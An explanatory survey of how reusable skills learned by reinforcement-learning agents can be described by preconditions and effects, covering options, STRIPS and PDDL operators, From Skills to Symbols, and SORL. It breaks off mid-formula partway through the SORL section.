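# Reusable skills described by preconditions and effects: how they are learned from reinforcement-learning agents and made readable

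## Skills, preconditions and effects: the ideas needed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it try actions and giving it numerical rewards for good results. Training usually produces a neural network that picks good actions, but its weights are long arrays of numbers that are hard for a person to interpret. One way to make the agent's behaviour readable is to divide it into reusable skills and describe each skill by its precondition, which must hold before the skill runs, and its effect, which is what has changed afterwards. For example, a skill for fetching a key could have the precondition that the key is on the floor and the effect that the agent has the key.

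Robot planners have used preconditions and effects since 1971, mostly in descriptions that people wrote by hand for routines that people had also programmed. When a skill is learned through training instead, a person or an algorithm must either work out the description afterwards or fix it first and train the skill to fit it. In both cases, the description may not match what the network does.

Reinforcement learning formalizes a skill as an option, and automated planning formalizes it as an operator. One small game is enough to compare the two.

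### The game as a Markov decision process

The board is five squares by five. A key lies in the bottom left corner, a door is in the middle of the right wall, and a monster moves at random, one square at a time. The agent can move up, down, left and right, pick up what lies on its square, and use the key on the door. Opening the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. Landing on the monster's square also ends the game, with no reward.

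A state is everything about the game that matters for what comes next. In this game, that is where the agent is, where the monster is, and whether the key is on the floor or in the agent's hand. The agent and the monster can be placed on different squares in 25 × 24 ways, and the key can be in either of two places, which makes 1,200 possible states before the game ends.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of such a game. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward to expect from that action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the usual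 measure of how good a policy is, the expected sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, opening the door on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, while opening it on the twentieth is worth only about 0.14, so a well-trained agent opens the door quickly. Its policy would fit in a table of 1,200 rows. No row is labelled "fetch the key", although an onlooker would say that the agent does this in every game it wins.

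### The skill as an option

Sutton and colleagues looked for the smallest extension of this framework that lets an agent choose whole courses of action as well as single steps. They called such a course of action an option and defined it as a triple (I, π, β). The initiation set I contains the states in which the option can start. The policy π selects actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

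An agent can select an option when it is in a state that belongs to I. The agent then draws an action from π, the game moves to a new state s′, and the option either stops, with probability β(s′), or continues with another action from π. When the option stops, the agent selects the next one. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

I and β also save work, because the policy needs to be defined only where the option can be running. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot's policy for docking with its battery charger might cover only the states in which the charger is in sight, and β would equal 1 when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

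"Fetch the key" follows the same pattern:

- **I**: the key is on the floor and the monster is more than two steps away from it. (Six squares lie within two steps of the corner. The monster can be on any of the other 19 and the agent on any of the 24 that the monster leaves free, so I has 456 states.)
- **π**: walk towards the corner, step around the monster, pick up the key on arrival.
- **β**: 0 inside I, 1 everywhere else.

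The option therefore ends when the agent has the key or when the monster comes too close to the corner, even if the agent doesn't have the key yet. It cannot end after fifty steps, because β depends only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues allow timeouts through a wider class, semi-Markov options, in which the policy and the stopping rule may depend on everything since the option began.

### The skill as an operator

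Twenty-eight years earlier, Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, had described a problem solver for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. It represented the world as a set of logical statements, such as AT(B, b) for "box B is at location b" and ATR(a) for "the robot is at location a". An operator had a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. For pushing object k from m to n, these were:

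- precondition: ATR(m) and AT(k, m)
- delete list: ATR(m), AT(k, m)
- add list: ATR(n), AT(k, n)

Fikes and Nilsson warned readers in a footnote not to confuse an operator with its "action routine". The routine turns the robot's wheels, while the operator only rewrites a list of statements during planning. Nearly all problems with readable skills arise when the operator's description doesn't match what the routine does.

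The lists contain only what changes. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed an extra axiom for every relation that an action did not change, such as one stating that boxes stay where they are when the robot walks past. In *STRIPS*, a technical note on the unfinished program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) replaced all of those axioms with the convention that whatever an operator does not list stays as it was. This convention allows operators to be short, but it is an assumption that may be false.

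Most planners today read operators in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wrote for a planning competition. It keeps the convention about unmentioned statements and replaces the delete list with the word "not". In PDDL, "fetch the key" looks like this:

```
(:action fetch-key
  :parameters (?k - key)
  :precondition (and (on-floor ?k) (unguarded ?k))
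  :effect (and (holding ?k)
               (not (on-floor ?k))))
```

The named statements `on-floor`, `unguarded` and `holding` are predicates, each true or false of a particular key in a particular state. Together with `open`, which applies to the door, they make up the vocabulary. `unguarded` means "the monster is more than two steps away from the key". It is phrased positively because *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2000) does not allow negations in STRIPS-style preconditions.

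In English the operator reads: *if the key is on the floor and the monster is not near it, the agent can fetch the key; afterwards the agent holds the key, and the key is no longer on the floor.*

A question mark marks a parameter, so `fetch-key` covers any key. Bacchus explains how a planner uses it. Each way of filling in the parameters gives one instance, called a grounded operator. The instance applies in a state if its precondition is true there, and it produces the next state by adding the positive effects, deleting the negated ones and leaving everything else unchanged. A game with a red key and a blue key has two instances of `fetch-key`. An `open-door` operator with one parameter for the key and another for the door would have fifteen instances in a game with five keys and three doors, but would still take up only four lines. This compression matters as much for readers as for planners.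 It requires a policy that works for every key, which training on the red key does not guarantee.

Suppose the goal is an open door. The STRIPS program first tried to prove the goal from the current statements. When the proof failed, it looked for an operator whose effects would let the proof continue, and took that operator's precondition as its next goal. Here it would find `open-door`, whose precondition is `holding`, then `fetch-key`, whose precondition is true at the start. It would find this two-step plan without simulating the monster.

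### Where the two forms match, and what the operator leaves out

The precondition of `fetch-key` is true in exactly the 456 states of the option's initiation set. Its effect corresponds to the states where the option terminates, since `holding` is true in every state where the option ends successfully. Two options can run in sequence only if the first stops inside the initiation set of the second, and a planner checks this from the descriptions alone, by comparing the first option's effects with the second's preconditions. *From Skills to Symbols*, a line of work from 2014 to 2018, proved that such descriptions are sufficient for planning.

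The operator matches the end of the option less closely than its start. The option's termination condition also equals 1 in states where the monster has cut the agent off, but the operator doesn't describe those states, so a planner that uses it assumes the option will succeed.

The operator also leaves out the agent's route and the time taken. It is the same whether the agent hugs the wall or crosses the middle of the board, and whether it takes one action or forty. Later versions of the language can restore some of this information. According to ICAPS's *PDDL2.1*, a page from the main planning conference, the 2002 version added numerical variables and actions with durations. But most descriptions that researchers extract from learned skills are of the plain kind, without durations.

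Side effects outside the vocabulary are harder to repair. After the skill has run, the agent is standing in the bottom left-hand corner, and the monster may have moved to the square in front of the door. Both facts matter a great deal for what comes next, but the vocabulary has no predicate for either. No operator written in it could include them, and more careful checking would not change that.

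The convention about unmentioned statements causes a further error, this time about a statement the vocabulary does include. The description of `fetch-key` lists no effect on `unguarded`, so a planner will assume that the monster is still at a distance. By then it may be only two steps away, which is close enough to make `unguarded` false. Adding `(not (unguarded ?k))` to the effect would be wrong more often than leaving it out, because it would put the monster near the key every time. The monster gets that close only if it stood exactly three steps away and its last move was towards the key. The 1971 delete list held statements that *might* no longer be true, so deleting one left open whether it was true. Planners that assume every unlisted statement is false cannot leave this open. Operators with probabilities can represent the uncertainty, and an extension of the language called PPDDL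 supports them.

### From raw states to predicates

The agent needs a way to determine whether `unguarded` is true. In the grid game, a line of code can measure the distance between the monster and the key. An agent that sees only pixels needs a mapping from images to the predicates that are true in them, called the abstraction function. For the grid game, this function sorts 1,200 states into four groups, because the key is either on the floor or in hand and the monster is either near it or not. The planner works only with these four groups, so operators cannot refer to differences between states in the same group.

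Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, used such a function for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that also involves a key and a door. Their program counted the key as picked up when the rectangle around the player overlapped the rectangle around the key. They also used the function in reverse, to define a skill from two symbolic states, one for before and one for after. The initiation set was all the screens that match the first state, and the termination condition was 1 on all the screens that match the second. Only the policy was left to learn. Because the description comes first and the skill is trained to satisfy it, a readable label is guaranteed, but training may fail to produce a working skill. Their networks learned ten of the thirteen subtasks set up this way.

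In that experiment, people supplied the abstraction function and the six named locations it relied on, but such a function can also be learned. In *PDSketch*, an extension of PDDL by Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), a programmer can name a predicate without defining it, and a neural network learns its meaning from recorded games. They tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with keys and doors. A model with no built-in structure solved 82% of tasks, and 62% when the grid held more objects than in training. A model whose programmer had declared a predicate `facing`, without defining it, and had separated objects' positions from their appearance solved 99% and 98% respectively. Because the two changes were made together, the improvement can't be credited to the predicate alone, but the choice of vocabulary clearly mattered a great deal. The drawback is that `facing` now means whatever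 the network computes, while a reader will assume it has its ordinary English meaning.

### Preconditions and conditional effects

The game's own `pick-up` action shows a distinction that is easy to miss. The agent can take this action on any square. On the key's square it gets the key, and anywhere else nothing happens. PDDL expresses this with "when":

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?k - key)
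  :precondition (and)
  :effect (when (here ?k)
            (and (holding ?k)
                 (not (on-floor ?k)))))
```

The precondition is empty, and `(here ?k)`, "the agent is on the key's square", is the condition of a conditional effect. As Ghallab and colleagues define it, the action remains feasible when the condition is false, but the effect does not occur. Moving `(here ?k)` into the precondition would give an operator that looks almost the same but means something else. Mao and colleagues treat a precondition as a property of the controller, the low-level policy that carries out the action. It marks where the controller can run at all, not what would happen if it ran elsewhere, whereas a conditional effect is a property of the world and marks when running the controller changes something.

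So preconditions and conditional effects have to be learned from different signals. Learning a precondition requires a signal from the controller that indicates whether it can execute. Learning a conditional effect only requires running the controller and comparing the states before and after. Mao and colleagues add that most reinforcement-learning environments accept every action in every state, which leaves all the preconditions empty. A record of ordinary play that contains only states and actions therefore provides no evidence about preconditions in the strict sense. A "precondition" that an algorithm extracts from such a record is a set of states from which the effect usually followed. That may be just what a reader wants to know, but it does not establish that the skill cannot run in other states, or that running it there is harmless.

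### Fidelity and readability

Fidelity is how well a description matches the real skill. Two measurable parts of it are soundness and coverage. Soundness is how often the skill does what its description specifies, in the states where the description applies. Coverage is the share of states that the description includes, out of all those where the skill works.

Suppose for simplicity that "fetch the key" succeeds from all 456 states of its initiation set and from no others. Shortening the precondition to "the key is on the floor" makes the description apply in 600 states. Its coverage is complete, but its soundness falls to 456 out of 600, or 76%. A more cautious precondition, "the key is on the floor and the monster is right in front of the door", is perfectly sound but covers only 24 of the 456 states, about 5%. Either number is easy to raise on its own, so reporting only one is of little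 use.

When a monster moves at random, states don't divide neatly into those where a skill works and those where it doesn't, so researchers have to choose a success rate as the threshold. Lyu and colleagues chose 90% over the last hundred attempts. One of their subtasks, moving from a ladder to the left of a rotating skull, reached 90% but soon dropped back to zero as its network continued training. The subtask's description hadn't changed, so a fidelity score applies only to a particular policy at a particular time.

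Neither measure detects what a description leaves out. The description of `fetch-key` can be perfectly sound and cover every state where the skill works, yet omit that the agent regularly ends up trapped in the corner.

Readability is how easily a person can follow a description and predict behaviour from it. A printed list of all 456 starting states would be more exact than the word "unguarded", but too long to be useful to a reader. Researchers estimate readability from the size of a description or test it on people, which is rarer and more convincing. Lyu and colleagues called interpretability "a qualitative metric" and presented graphs of the training process for the reader to judge, without using either method.

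How hard this is depends on what researchers start with. In the table below, a finished agent counts as having skills even if nobody has divided its behaviour into pieces. A capability is a change that such an agent can bring about by its own planning or policy, even if no single stored skill corresponds to it.

| Case | Starts with | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| From Skills to Symbols | Skills | A vocabulary, and operators written in it |
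| SORL and SEADS | Vocabulary | Skills together with their descriptions |
| Capability discovery | Both: a finished agent and a vocabulary | Which capabilities the agent has, and a description of each |
| Probabilistic capability models | Both: a finished agent and a vocabulary | Descriptions with probabilities for the outcomes |
| SkillWrapper | Skills | Predicates with names, and operators that use them |
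| SCALAR and SkillForge | Neither in finished form | Skills, with descriptions that a language model writes |

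## Deriving the symbols from given skills: From Skills to Symbols

Since the early 1990s, researchers had written programs that learn the preconditions and effects of existing robot controllers, but a person always chose the symbols first. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) removed that step in *From Skills to Symbols*. They took the skills as given and asked which symbols a planner needs in order to use them.

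"From Skills to Symbols" opens with the example of a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock, first on a small grid, then on a much larger one, then in a real room with sensors and motors. Without skills, each version is harder than the last. With skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and using the key, all three versions can be described by the same four yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is near the key, is next to the lock and holds the key, and whether the lock is open. A bigger world makes the skills harder to build, but once they exist, the description doesn't have to grow.

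### Testing a plan

A plan here is a fixed sequence of skills without branches. To find out whether an agent can carry it out, a planner has to know where each skill can start and where it may end. The starting states of a skill o are its initiation set, which serves as its precondition set, I(o). The end states depend on where the agent was before, so Konidaris and colleagues define the image of a skill from a set of states X. It contains every state that the agent might be in after running the skill from somewhere in X:

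Im(X, o) = { s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X }

Let Z₀ be the set of states where the plan might begin, Z₁ the image of the first skill from Z₀, Z₂ the image of the second skill from Z₁, and so on. The plan o₁, …, oₙ is feasible if and only if

Z₀ ⊆ I(o₁), Z₁ ⊆ I(o₂), …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ I(oₙ)

A plan passes the test only if each skill can start in every state where the skills before it may have left the agent. The goal counts as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states.

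This test rejects a plan even if it can fail only rarely. In the grid game with the monster, "fetch the key" sometimes stops because the monster has cut the agent off. The image includes those endings, in which the agent has no key, so part of it lies outside the precondition set of "open the door" and the two-step plan fails the test. The `fetch-key` operator made the same plan look safe because it listed only the successful ending.

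### Why these symbols are sufficient, and in what sense they are necessary

In this work, a symbol is a name for a set of states, together with a test that recognizes them. "And" between two symbols corresponds to the intersection of their sets, "or" to the union, and "not" to the complement. One set lies inside another if no state is in the first but not the second, so a program that can perform these operations can run the whole plan test on symbols.

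In *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) proved that representing every precondition set and computing images is enough to judge any plan from any set of starting states. The short proof consists of running the test above from left to right.

Their argument for necessity starts from the words "if and only if". Any other correct test must give the same result for every plan, so they argue that it must express the same conditions for each pair of successive skills. They concede that in some environment every skill might set flags showing which skills can run next, so a planner could read the flags and ignore the images. They reply that for any such shortcut, an adversary can construct another environment where it gives the wrong answer. The 2018 version omits this exception and states that any other test is either incorrect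 or equivalent.

So the symbols are necessary for a method that has to work in every environment. In a particular game, a planner might need fewer, especially if it only has one or two goals. The 2014 paper also asserts the adversarial construction in one sentence without carrying it out, so its claim that the symbols are necessary is less well supported than its claim that they are sufficient.

Both halves of the argument assume that the agent observes the full state, that its set of skills is finite and fixed, and that a plan counts only if it is certain to succeed. The argument establishes which sets of states a vocabulary needs symbols for. It holds whatever the symbols are called, and in these experiments their names are numbers.

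### Skills with simple images

Computing the image can be infeasible because a skill may send each starting state to its own arbitrary end state, in which case no description of the image is shorter than a complete list. A compact description is possible only if the skills behave regularly, and Konidaris and colleagues identify two kinds of skill that do.

A subgoal skill ends in the same set of states wherever it starts, so one effect set per skill replaces all its images. The planner compares each effect set with each precondition set once, and draws an arrow from one skill to another if the first skill's effect set lies entirely inside the second's precondition set. Planning then means finding a path along the arrows, and the agent can discard the raw states. However, the agent can plan only for goals that contain a complete effect set.

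Few real skills satisfy this definition exactly. For example, a hand that moves to a button from the left will stop slightly to the left of it. Konidaris and colleagues therefore add a weak version, in which the end state may depend on the start state as long as the difference never changes which skills can run next. The hand in the example can still press the button from where it stops.

The second kind, abstract subgoal skills, change some variables and leave the others alone. When a robot grasps a bottle, its arm and the bottle move but the cupboard door does not. The list of variables that a skill changes is its mask, and the image becomes

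Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o))

"Project" means dropping every restriction that X places on the variables in the mask and keeping the rest. For example, if the cupboard, which the grasp does not affect, was open before the grasp, it is still open afterwards. STRIPS assumes by convention that unmentioned statements stay as they were, whereas here the mask comes from what the skill does to the raw variables.

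A skill that fits neither definition may still fit after partitioning, which splits its initiation set and treats each part as a separate skill. For example, "walk through the door you are facing" ends in a different room for each door, so its end states depend on where the agent starts. If it is split into one skill per door, each of those skills satisfies the subgoal condition.

During "fetch the key", the monster moves while the agent walks, so the monster's position belongs in the mask, but its final position depends partly on where it started. An effect set that ignores this dependence describes the agent and the key correctly but the monster only approximately. The error is harmless if later skills can start regardless of the monster's position.

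Konidaris and colleagues therefore recommend training skills shaped like a funnel, which can start from many states and reliably end in few. Such skills are easier to chain and have shorter descriptions.

### From sets to operators

To produce a file that an ordinary planner can read, the program first groups the raw variables into factors. Two variables belong to the same factor if exactly the same skills change them. The program then creates a symbol for each set of values that a skill can leave a factor with. This works well when the factors vary independently in a skill's effect set. When they don't, the program may need a symbol for every combination, and the number of symbols can grow exponentially.

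Finally, the program searches for combinations of symbols whose states all lie inside a skill's precondition set, and writes an operator for each one. The preconditions therefore consist of the effects of other skills, and one skill can have several operators.

If every skill satisfies the strict subgoal condition, the symbols predicted after a plan describe exactly the states the agent might be in. Konidaris and colleagues call such a model sound, a logical property rather than a success rate. Under the weak condition, the symbols may also cover states the agent cannot be in, but the model can still be used to determine correctly whether any plan can be executed.

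From Skills to Symbols tests this on the continuous playroom, a simulated room in which an agent controls an eye, a hand and a marker. The room contains a light switch, a bell, a ball, a red button, a green button and a monkey. The agent has 20 skills, such as moving the hand to the ball, and observes 33 continuous features, most of them distances. The hardest goal is to make the monkey cry out, which requires throwing the ball at the bell while the music is on and the light is off.

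For this test the researchers wrote the precondition and effect sets by hand, as small decision trees. A program converted them in about half a second into 6 factors, 20 symbols and a set of operators, including this one:

```
(:action interact_greenbutton
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (symbol1) (symbol2) (symbol3))
  :effect (and (symbol17) (not (symbol18))))
```

The decision trees show that `symbol1` means the hand is over the green button, `symbol2` means the eye is over the green button, and `symbol3` means the light is on. `symbol17` means the music is playing, and `symbol18` means it is off.

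In this scheme, switching a symbol off with `not` only removes it from the description of the current state, without asserting its opposite. For example, `(not (symbol18))` withdraws the guarantee that the music is off, much as the STRIPS delete list would have done. This avoids the error that the convention caused for `unguarded`. A skill during which the monster moves would switch off the symbols for the monster's position. Since preconditions only ever require symbols to be on, the planner could no longer rely on them.

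Using these operators, the standard planner FF found a 13-step plan for the monkey in 2.77 milliseconds. A simple search directly over the sets of states took 3.15 seconds, though some of that difference comes from FF's better search strategy rather than from the symbols. More remarkably, the plan is certain to work for any arrangement of the objects.

### Replacing sets with probabilities

That guarantee no longer held when the sets were learned from data. Konidaris and colleagues let the agent run skills at random, collected 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each set, and trained decision trees on them. The learned trees were close to the handwritten ones but not identical. In the handwritten version, moving the hand to the green button leaves it within 0.05 units, and pressing the button requires it to be within 0.05 units. The learned tree for pressing set one of these limits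 at 0.046. If the hand might stop at 0.048, the effect set no longer fits inside the precondition set, and the planner rejects a plan that works every time. The tree also required a light level above 0.44, although any level above zero is enough.

*Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015) gave three reasons for abandoning sets. A set can't represent uncertainty about its boundary. It also doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million outcome from a common one, so a planner can't use it to calculate expected rewards. Finally, a test on sets can only show whether a plan is certain to run, but most useful plans have some chance of failing.

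A set had been doing two jobs, and the new version separates them. For "where might the agent be?", it uses a probability distribution over states. For "can the skill start here?", it uses a classifier that returns a probability for each state. If Z₀ is now the distribution over starting states, the probability that the agent can execute the whole plan is

P(plan) = ∏ⱼ ∫ P(s ∈ I(oⱼ)) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds

Each factor in the product is the chance that skill j can start, averaged over the states where the previous skills may have left the agent. To get from one distribution to the next, the planner multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the skill can start there, rescales the results to add up to one, and computes where the skill leads.

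Suppose the agent can certainly start "fetch the key" and ends up with the key in hand nine times out of ten. The chance that it can then start "open the door" is 1 × 0.9, or 90%. This plan fails the test on sets.

The theorem for the probabilistic version states only that these ingredients are sufficient. In the set version, a subgoal skill only had to be able to end in the same states from every start, but now the probability of ending in each state must also be the same from every start.

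PPDDL, a probabilistic planning language, allows uncertain effects but not uncertain preconditions. Konidaris and colleagues worked around this with an extra symbol, `notfailed`, that every operator requires. If a skill has an 80% chance of being able to start, its operator has a 20% chance of switching `notfailed` off, which ends the plan.

### The Treasure Game

*From Skills to Symbols* tests the probabilistic version on the Treasure Game, a platform game on a 528-by-528-pixel screen. The agent has to collect a key, unlock a door, take the treasure and return to the ladder where it started. Turning either of two handles opens one of two further doors and closes the other. Nine numbers describe the state, among them the positions of the agent, key and treasure.

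The agent has nine skills, such as climbing a ladder, jumping left or walking right until something is in the way. The shortest plan that can win uses 42 of them in a row, which amounts to about 3,800 basic actions. The agent learned its description in five steps:

1. **Run the skills.** The agent executed 100 randomly chosen skills in a row and repeated this 40 times. Before and after each skill it recorded the state and which skills could start there.
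2. **Split them.** For each skill, a clustering algorithm grouped the results by which variables had changed and where they ended up. If two groups came from clearly different starting states, the program treated them as two skills. If the starting states overlapped, it treated them as one skill with two possible outcomes, and took the probabilities from how often each had occurred. The nine skills became 39.
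3. **Fit the models.** For each of the 39, the program trained a classifier to estimate whether the skill can start in a given state, and fitted a probability density to its end states.
4. **Create the symbols.** This produced seven factors and 30 symbols, ten of them for the agent's horizontal position and nine for its height.
5. **Write the operators.** For each plausible combination of symbols, the program drew 100 sample states and estimated how likely the skill was to start. It discarded combinations below 5% and treated those above 95% as certain.

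The record of which skills could start is the signal from the controller that learning a true precondition requires.

The result was a file of 345 operators. One of them describes a jump to the left from a concrete block in the middle of the screen. Besides `notfailed`, its precondition consists of `symbol28` and `symbol29`, which together place the agent on the block. It has two possible effects:

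| Outcome | Probability | Switched on | Switched off | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lands on a ledge | 53% | `symbol20`, `symbol1` | `symbol28`, `symbol29` | 36.32 |
| The agent misses and falls to the floor | 47% | `symbol17`, `symbol1` | `symbol28`, `symbol29` | 62.39 |

`symbol1` is the agent's new horizontal position, which is the same in both cases, while `symbol20` and `symbol17` are two different heights. The miss has a larger penalty because the agent has to wait until it has finished falling. A person writing the operator by hand would probably have listed only the successful jump.

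A standard probabilistic planner needed 35 milliseconds to plan for the key and 181 milliseconds for the full 42-step task. Konidaris and colleagues did not report how often the agent won when following these plans, or whether the predicted probabilities matched the observed ones. The experiment therefore shows that planning with the description is fast, but leaves the description's accuracy largely untested.

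Some of the operators are certainly wrong. At the height of the top ladder, the screen has only one open square, so every training example at that height was a success. The classifier learned that the agent can climb down from anywhere high enough, and the program generated many operators for positions inside solid concrete. These do no harm in planning because the agent never gets there, but a person reading the file cannot tell which operators to skip.

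### A robot, a bottle and a light switch

The 2018 experiment used a two-armed robot called Anathema Device, which had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. The researchers arranged the task so that the skills interfered with each other. The robot couldn't open either container while it held the bottle. A bright light inside the cupboard stopped it from seeing the bottle there, and the open cupboard door blocked access to the light switch.

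The researchers selected 167 skill executions by hand as training data, aiming to cover the possibilities evenly. A compression step reduced the robot's depth images, position and joint angles to 30 numbers per state. The program used these numbers to produce 12 operators, few enough for the researchers to print and discuss every one.

The planner found a plan in each direction in about five milliseconds. To move the bottle to the cupboard, the robot first opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, switched off the light and opened the door, then went back for the bottle. This order followed from preconditions that the robot had learned from its own sensor data, and nobody had programmed it.

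Some of the probabilities in these operators reflect what the robot really did, while others are errors of learning. One operator says that opening the cooler fails about 8% of the time, because in one of 13 attempts the robot pushed too hard and the lid bounced shut. Another gives a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch, but this never happened, and the number comes from a compression error in a single recording. The 14% chance that turning the switch on fails is also an error of learning. A fourth operator gives a 24% chance that closing the cupboard turns the light on, and a reader can't tell from the operator alone whether the door really knocks the switch.

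Konidaris and colleagues deliberately use distributions that combine randomness in the world with uncertainty from learning and from abstraction. The source of a risk makes little difference to a cautious planner, but someone who wants to understand the robot needs to know it.

### What a reader can make of the symbols

These symbols have an advantage over a handwritten vocabulary because they come from what the skills do. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a robot in a room. If its skills drive it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols that could be named `AtLeftWall` and `AtRightWall`. If its skills follow the walls and stop at corners, it needs symbols like `LowerLeftCorner` instead, although the room is the same. A person choosing the vocabulary in advance could easily include distinctions the skills don't need or omit some they depend on.

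But the program writes `symbol4` rather than `AtLeftWall`, and a number's meaning can change from one version of an operator to another. In the 2014 paper's version of the green-button operator, `symbol1` means that the light is on and `symbol3` means that the hand is over the button. In the 2018 version, these meanings are swapped.

To find out what a symbol means, someone has to inspect the states it picks out. For the Treasure Game, the researchers drew 50 samples from each symbol in an operator and looked at where they appeared on the screen. For the robot, they averaged 200 samples into a blurred picture, decided what it showed, and typed comments such as "Cupboard closed" next to the symbols in the planning problems. They did not test whether other people would have chosen the same words. This work is tedious but possible with 30 symbols. It grows with the number of symbols, and someone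 must repeat it for each new set of skills.

The English labels also imply more than the symbols contain. `symbol3` has the comment "Arm stowed", and its picture shows only a particular arm position. In the operators it serves as the condition "not carrying anything", because the robot raises its arm higher when it holds an object. A robot holding a bottle with its arm stowed would still satisfy the symbol, so a reader who had inferred that it was carrying nothing would be wrong.

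A vocabulary that suffices for planning can also leave out what a person would mention first. The robot has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". The operator for picking the bottle up from the cupboard instead requires an empty gripper and the symbol for "the bottle is not in the cooler". There is one bottle and it can be in only three places, so these two conditions together imply that it is in the cupboard, and the program needed no other symbol. A reader has to reconstruct that reasoning to see why picking something up from a cupboard depends on a cooler. If someone added a second bottle, the description would fail, though nothing in its wording shows this.

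These experiments are also only indirect evidence about trained agents, because people supplied the skills in all three. The skills in the Treasure Game were simple control loops, and the robot's were handwritten motor programs whose starting conditions the programmers knew. The theory applies to any option, including one whose policy is a neural network. However, a trained network will produce an action in any state, so someone must first decide which states should count as valid starting points for the skill.

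### Symbols that carry over to new tasks

The operators in these experiments take no parameters, so each door needs its own symbols and operators. *Symbol Acquisition for Task-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2013) had suggested parameters such as the location of a door or the object the robot is about to grasp, but the later papers left them for future work. *Learning Portable Representations* calls this lack of generality "a major shortcoming", since the learned symbols are specific to one task.

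*Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) summarizes two remedies. Agent-centred symbols describe what the agent's own sensors detect, such as a ladder directly above it, rather than its map coordinates. The rule for climbing a ladder is then the same on every level. Where each ladder leads differs between levels, and the agent stores this as numbered labels that fill the operator's parameters. On a new level, it only has to learn how its skills change the labels. James and colleagues tested this on ten levels of the Treasure Game, and the agent needed fewer samples for each new level as it gained experience.

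Object-centred symbols describe one object at a time. The program groups objects into types according to how they respond to skills. For example, a door opens when the agent tries to toggle it and a chest does not, so they belong to different types. James and colleagues used this method in *Minecraft*, with skills such as walking to an item, on five tasks that placed the doors and objects differently. The agent saw each object as an image, compressed to 40 numbers. It stopped learning when its model predicted that the best plan would work, so the number of operators it could reuse depends on that prediction.

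One operator from that experiment describes breaking a block of gold. It requires the agent to be in front of a gold block (`rep_15`), at a certain location (`rep_17`), while the block is whole (`rep_2`). Only the location has to be relearned for the next task, so a reader can work out once what `rep_2` looks like and reuse the answer. The names still come from a counter, and people still have to look at pictures to interpret them. SkillWrapper uses a foundation model to do this interpretation.

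James and colleagues also let the agent build new skills from the ones it was given. Their program turns the learned description into a graph, picks out important nodes, and makes the shortest path to each into a longer skill. It then derives new symbols for these longer skills and can repeat the process. Plans become shorter at each level, but uncertainty grows. A symbol at the second level is a distribution over symbols at the first, so readers have to work down through the levels to understand it.

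This still requires a person to supply the first set of skills. Oddi, Sartor and colleagues also removed that requirement. Their agent discovers its own options, and a program then builds a PPDDL description from them. Nobody designed the skills or the symbols, so a reader of the description has to work out what each skill does and what each symbol means.

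## Learning skills and descriptions together in a given vocabulary: SORL and SEADS

In From Skills to Symbols, people supplied the skills and a program derived the symbols. In SORL and SEADS, two systems from 2022, people supply the predicates and the abstraction function, and the agent learns its skills and their operators together. The predicates have English names from the beginning, so nobody has to inspect averaged pictures to find out what a symbol means. But the descriptions can only contain distinctions that someone thought of before training began.

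### Earlier systems with handwritten operators

In two earlier systems, people wrote the operators as well as the predicates. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 20-by-20 grid where the agent has to enter a particular square through a door. The rules stated that the agent must activate the door and then push it. A planner turned these rules into a plan to walk to the door, activate it, push it and walk through. The rules did not specify how hard to push or which way to turn the doorknob, so the agent learned those details through reinforcement learning.

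Handwritten rules can be wrong too. The printed rule for pushing requires the agent to stand on the square behind the door, which it can only reach once the door is open. In the plan that follows, the agent pushes from in front of the door, so the printed rule is presumably a slip.

SDRL, the 2019 conference paper behind the earlier *Montezuma's Revenge* example, kept the handwritten rules. Lyu and colleagues argued that the rules could be rough, because the program also tracked each subtask's success ratio over its last 100 attempts. A subtask below the 90% threshold received a 100-point penalty, so the planner learned to avoid it. This could keep a bad operator out of the agent's plans, but it could not correct the operator or add a new one.

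### How SORL finds its operators

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Creativity of AI*, removed the handwritten operators. Their system SORL, short for Symbolic Options for Reinforcement Learning, starts with no operators and a single option. This "global option" can start anywhere, takes random actions and stops as soon as any predicate becomes true or false. In each game, SORL goes through the same loop:

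1. The program looks at its record of symbolic changes, each stored as a pair of states (before, after), and writes one operator for each pair.
2. A planner, Metric-FF, searches for a sequence of operators that earns more reward than the last plan did. If it finds none, the agent uses the last plan again.
3. The agent runs the option belonging to each operator in the plan. Each option has its own policy, which earns an extra reward when the operator's effect comes true.
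4. If the game is still going after the plan, the global option explores at random, and any new symbolic change goes into the record.
5. The program trains the options on their recent experience and updates the success ratio of each operator.

The success ratio also steers practice. While the agent is practising an operator, the planner counts its reward as

ρ = average reward from the game + c(1 − success ratio)

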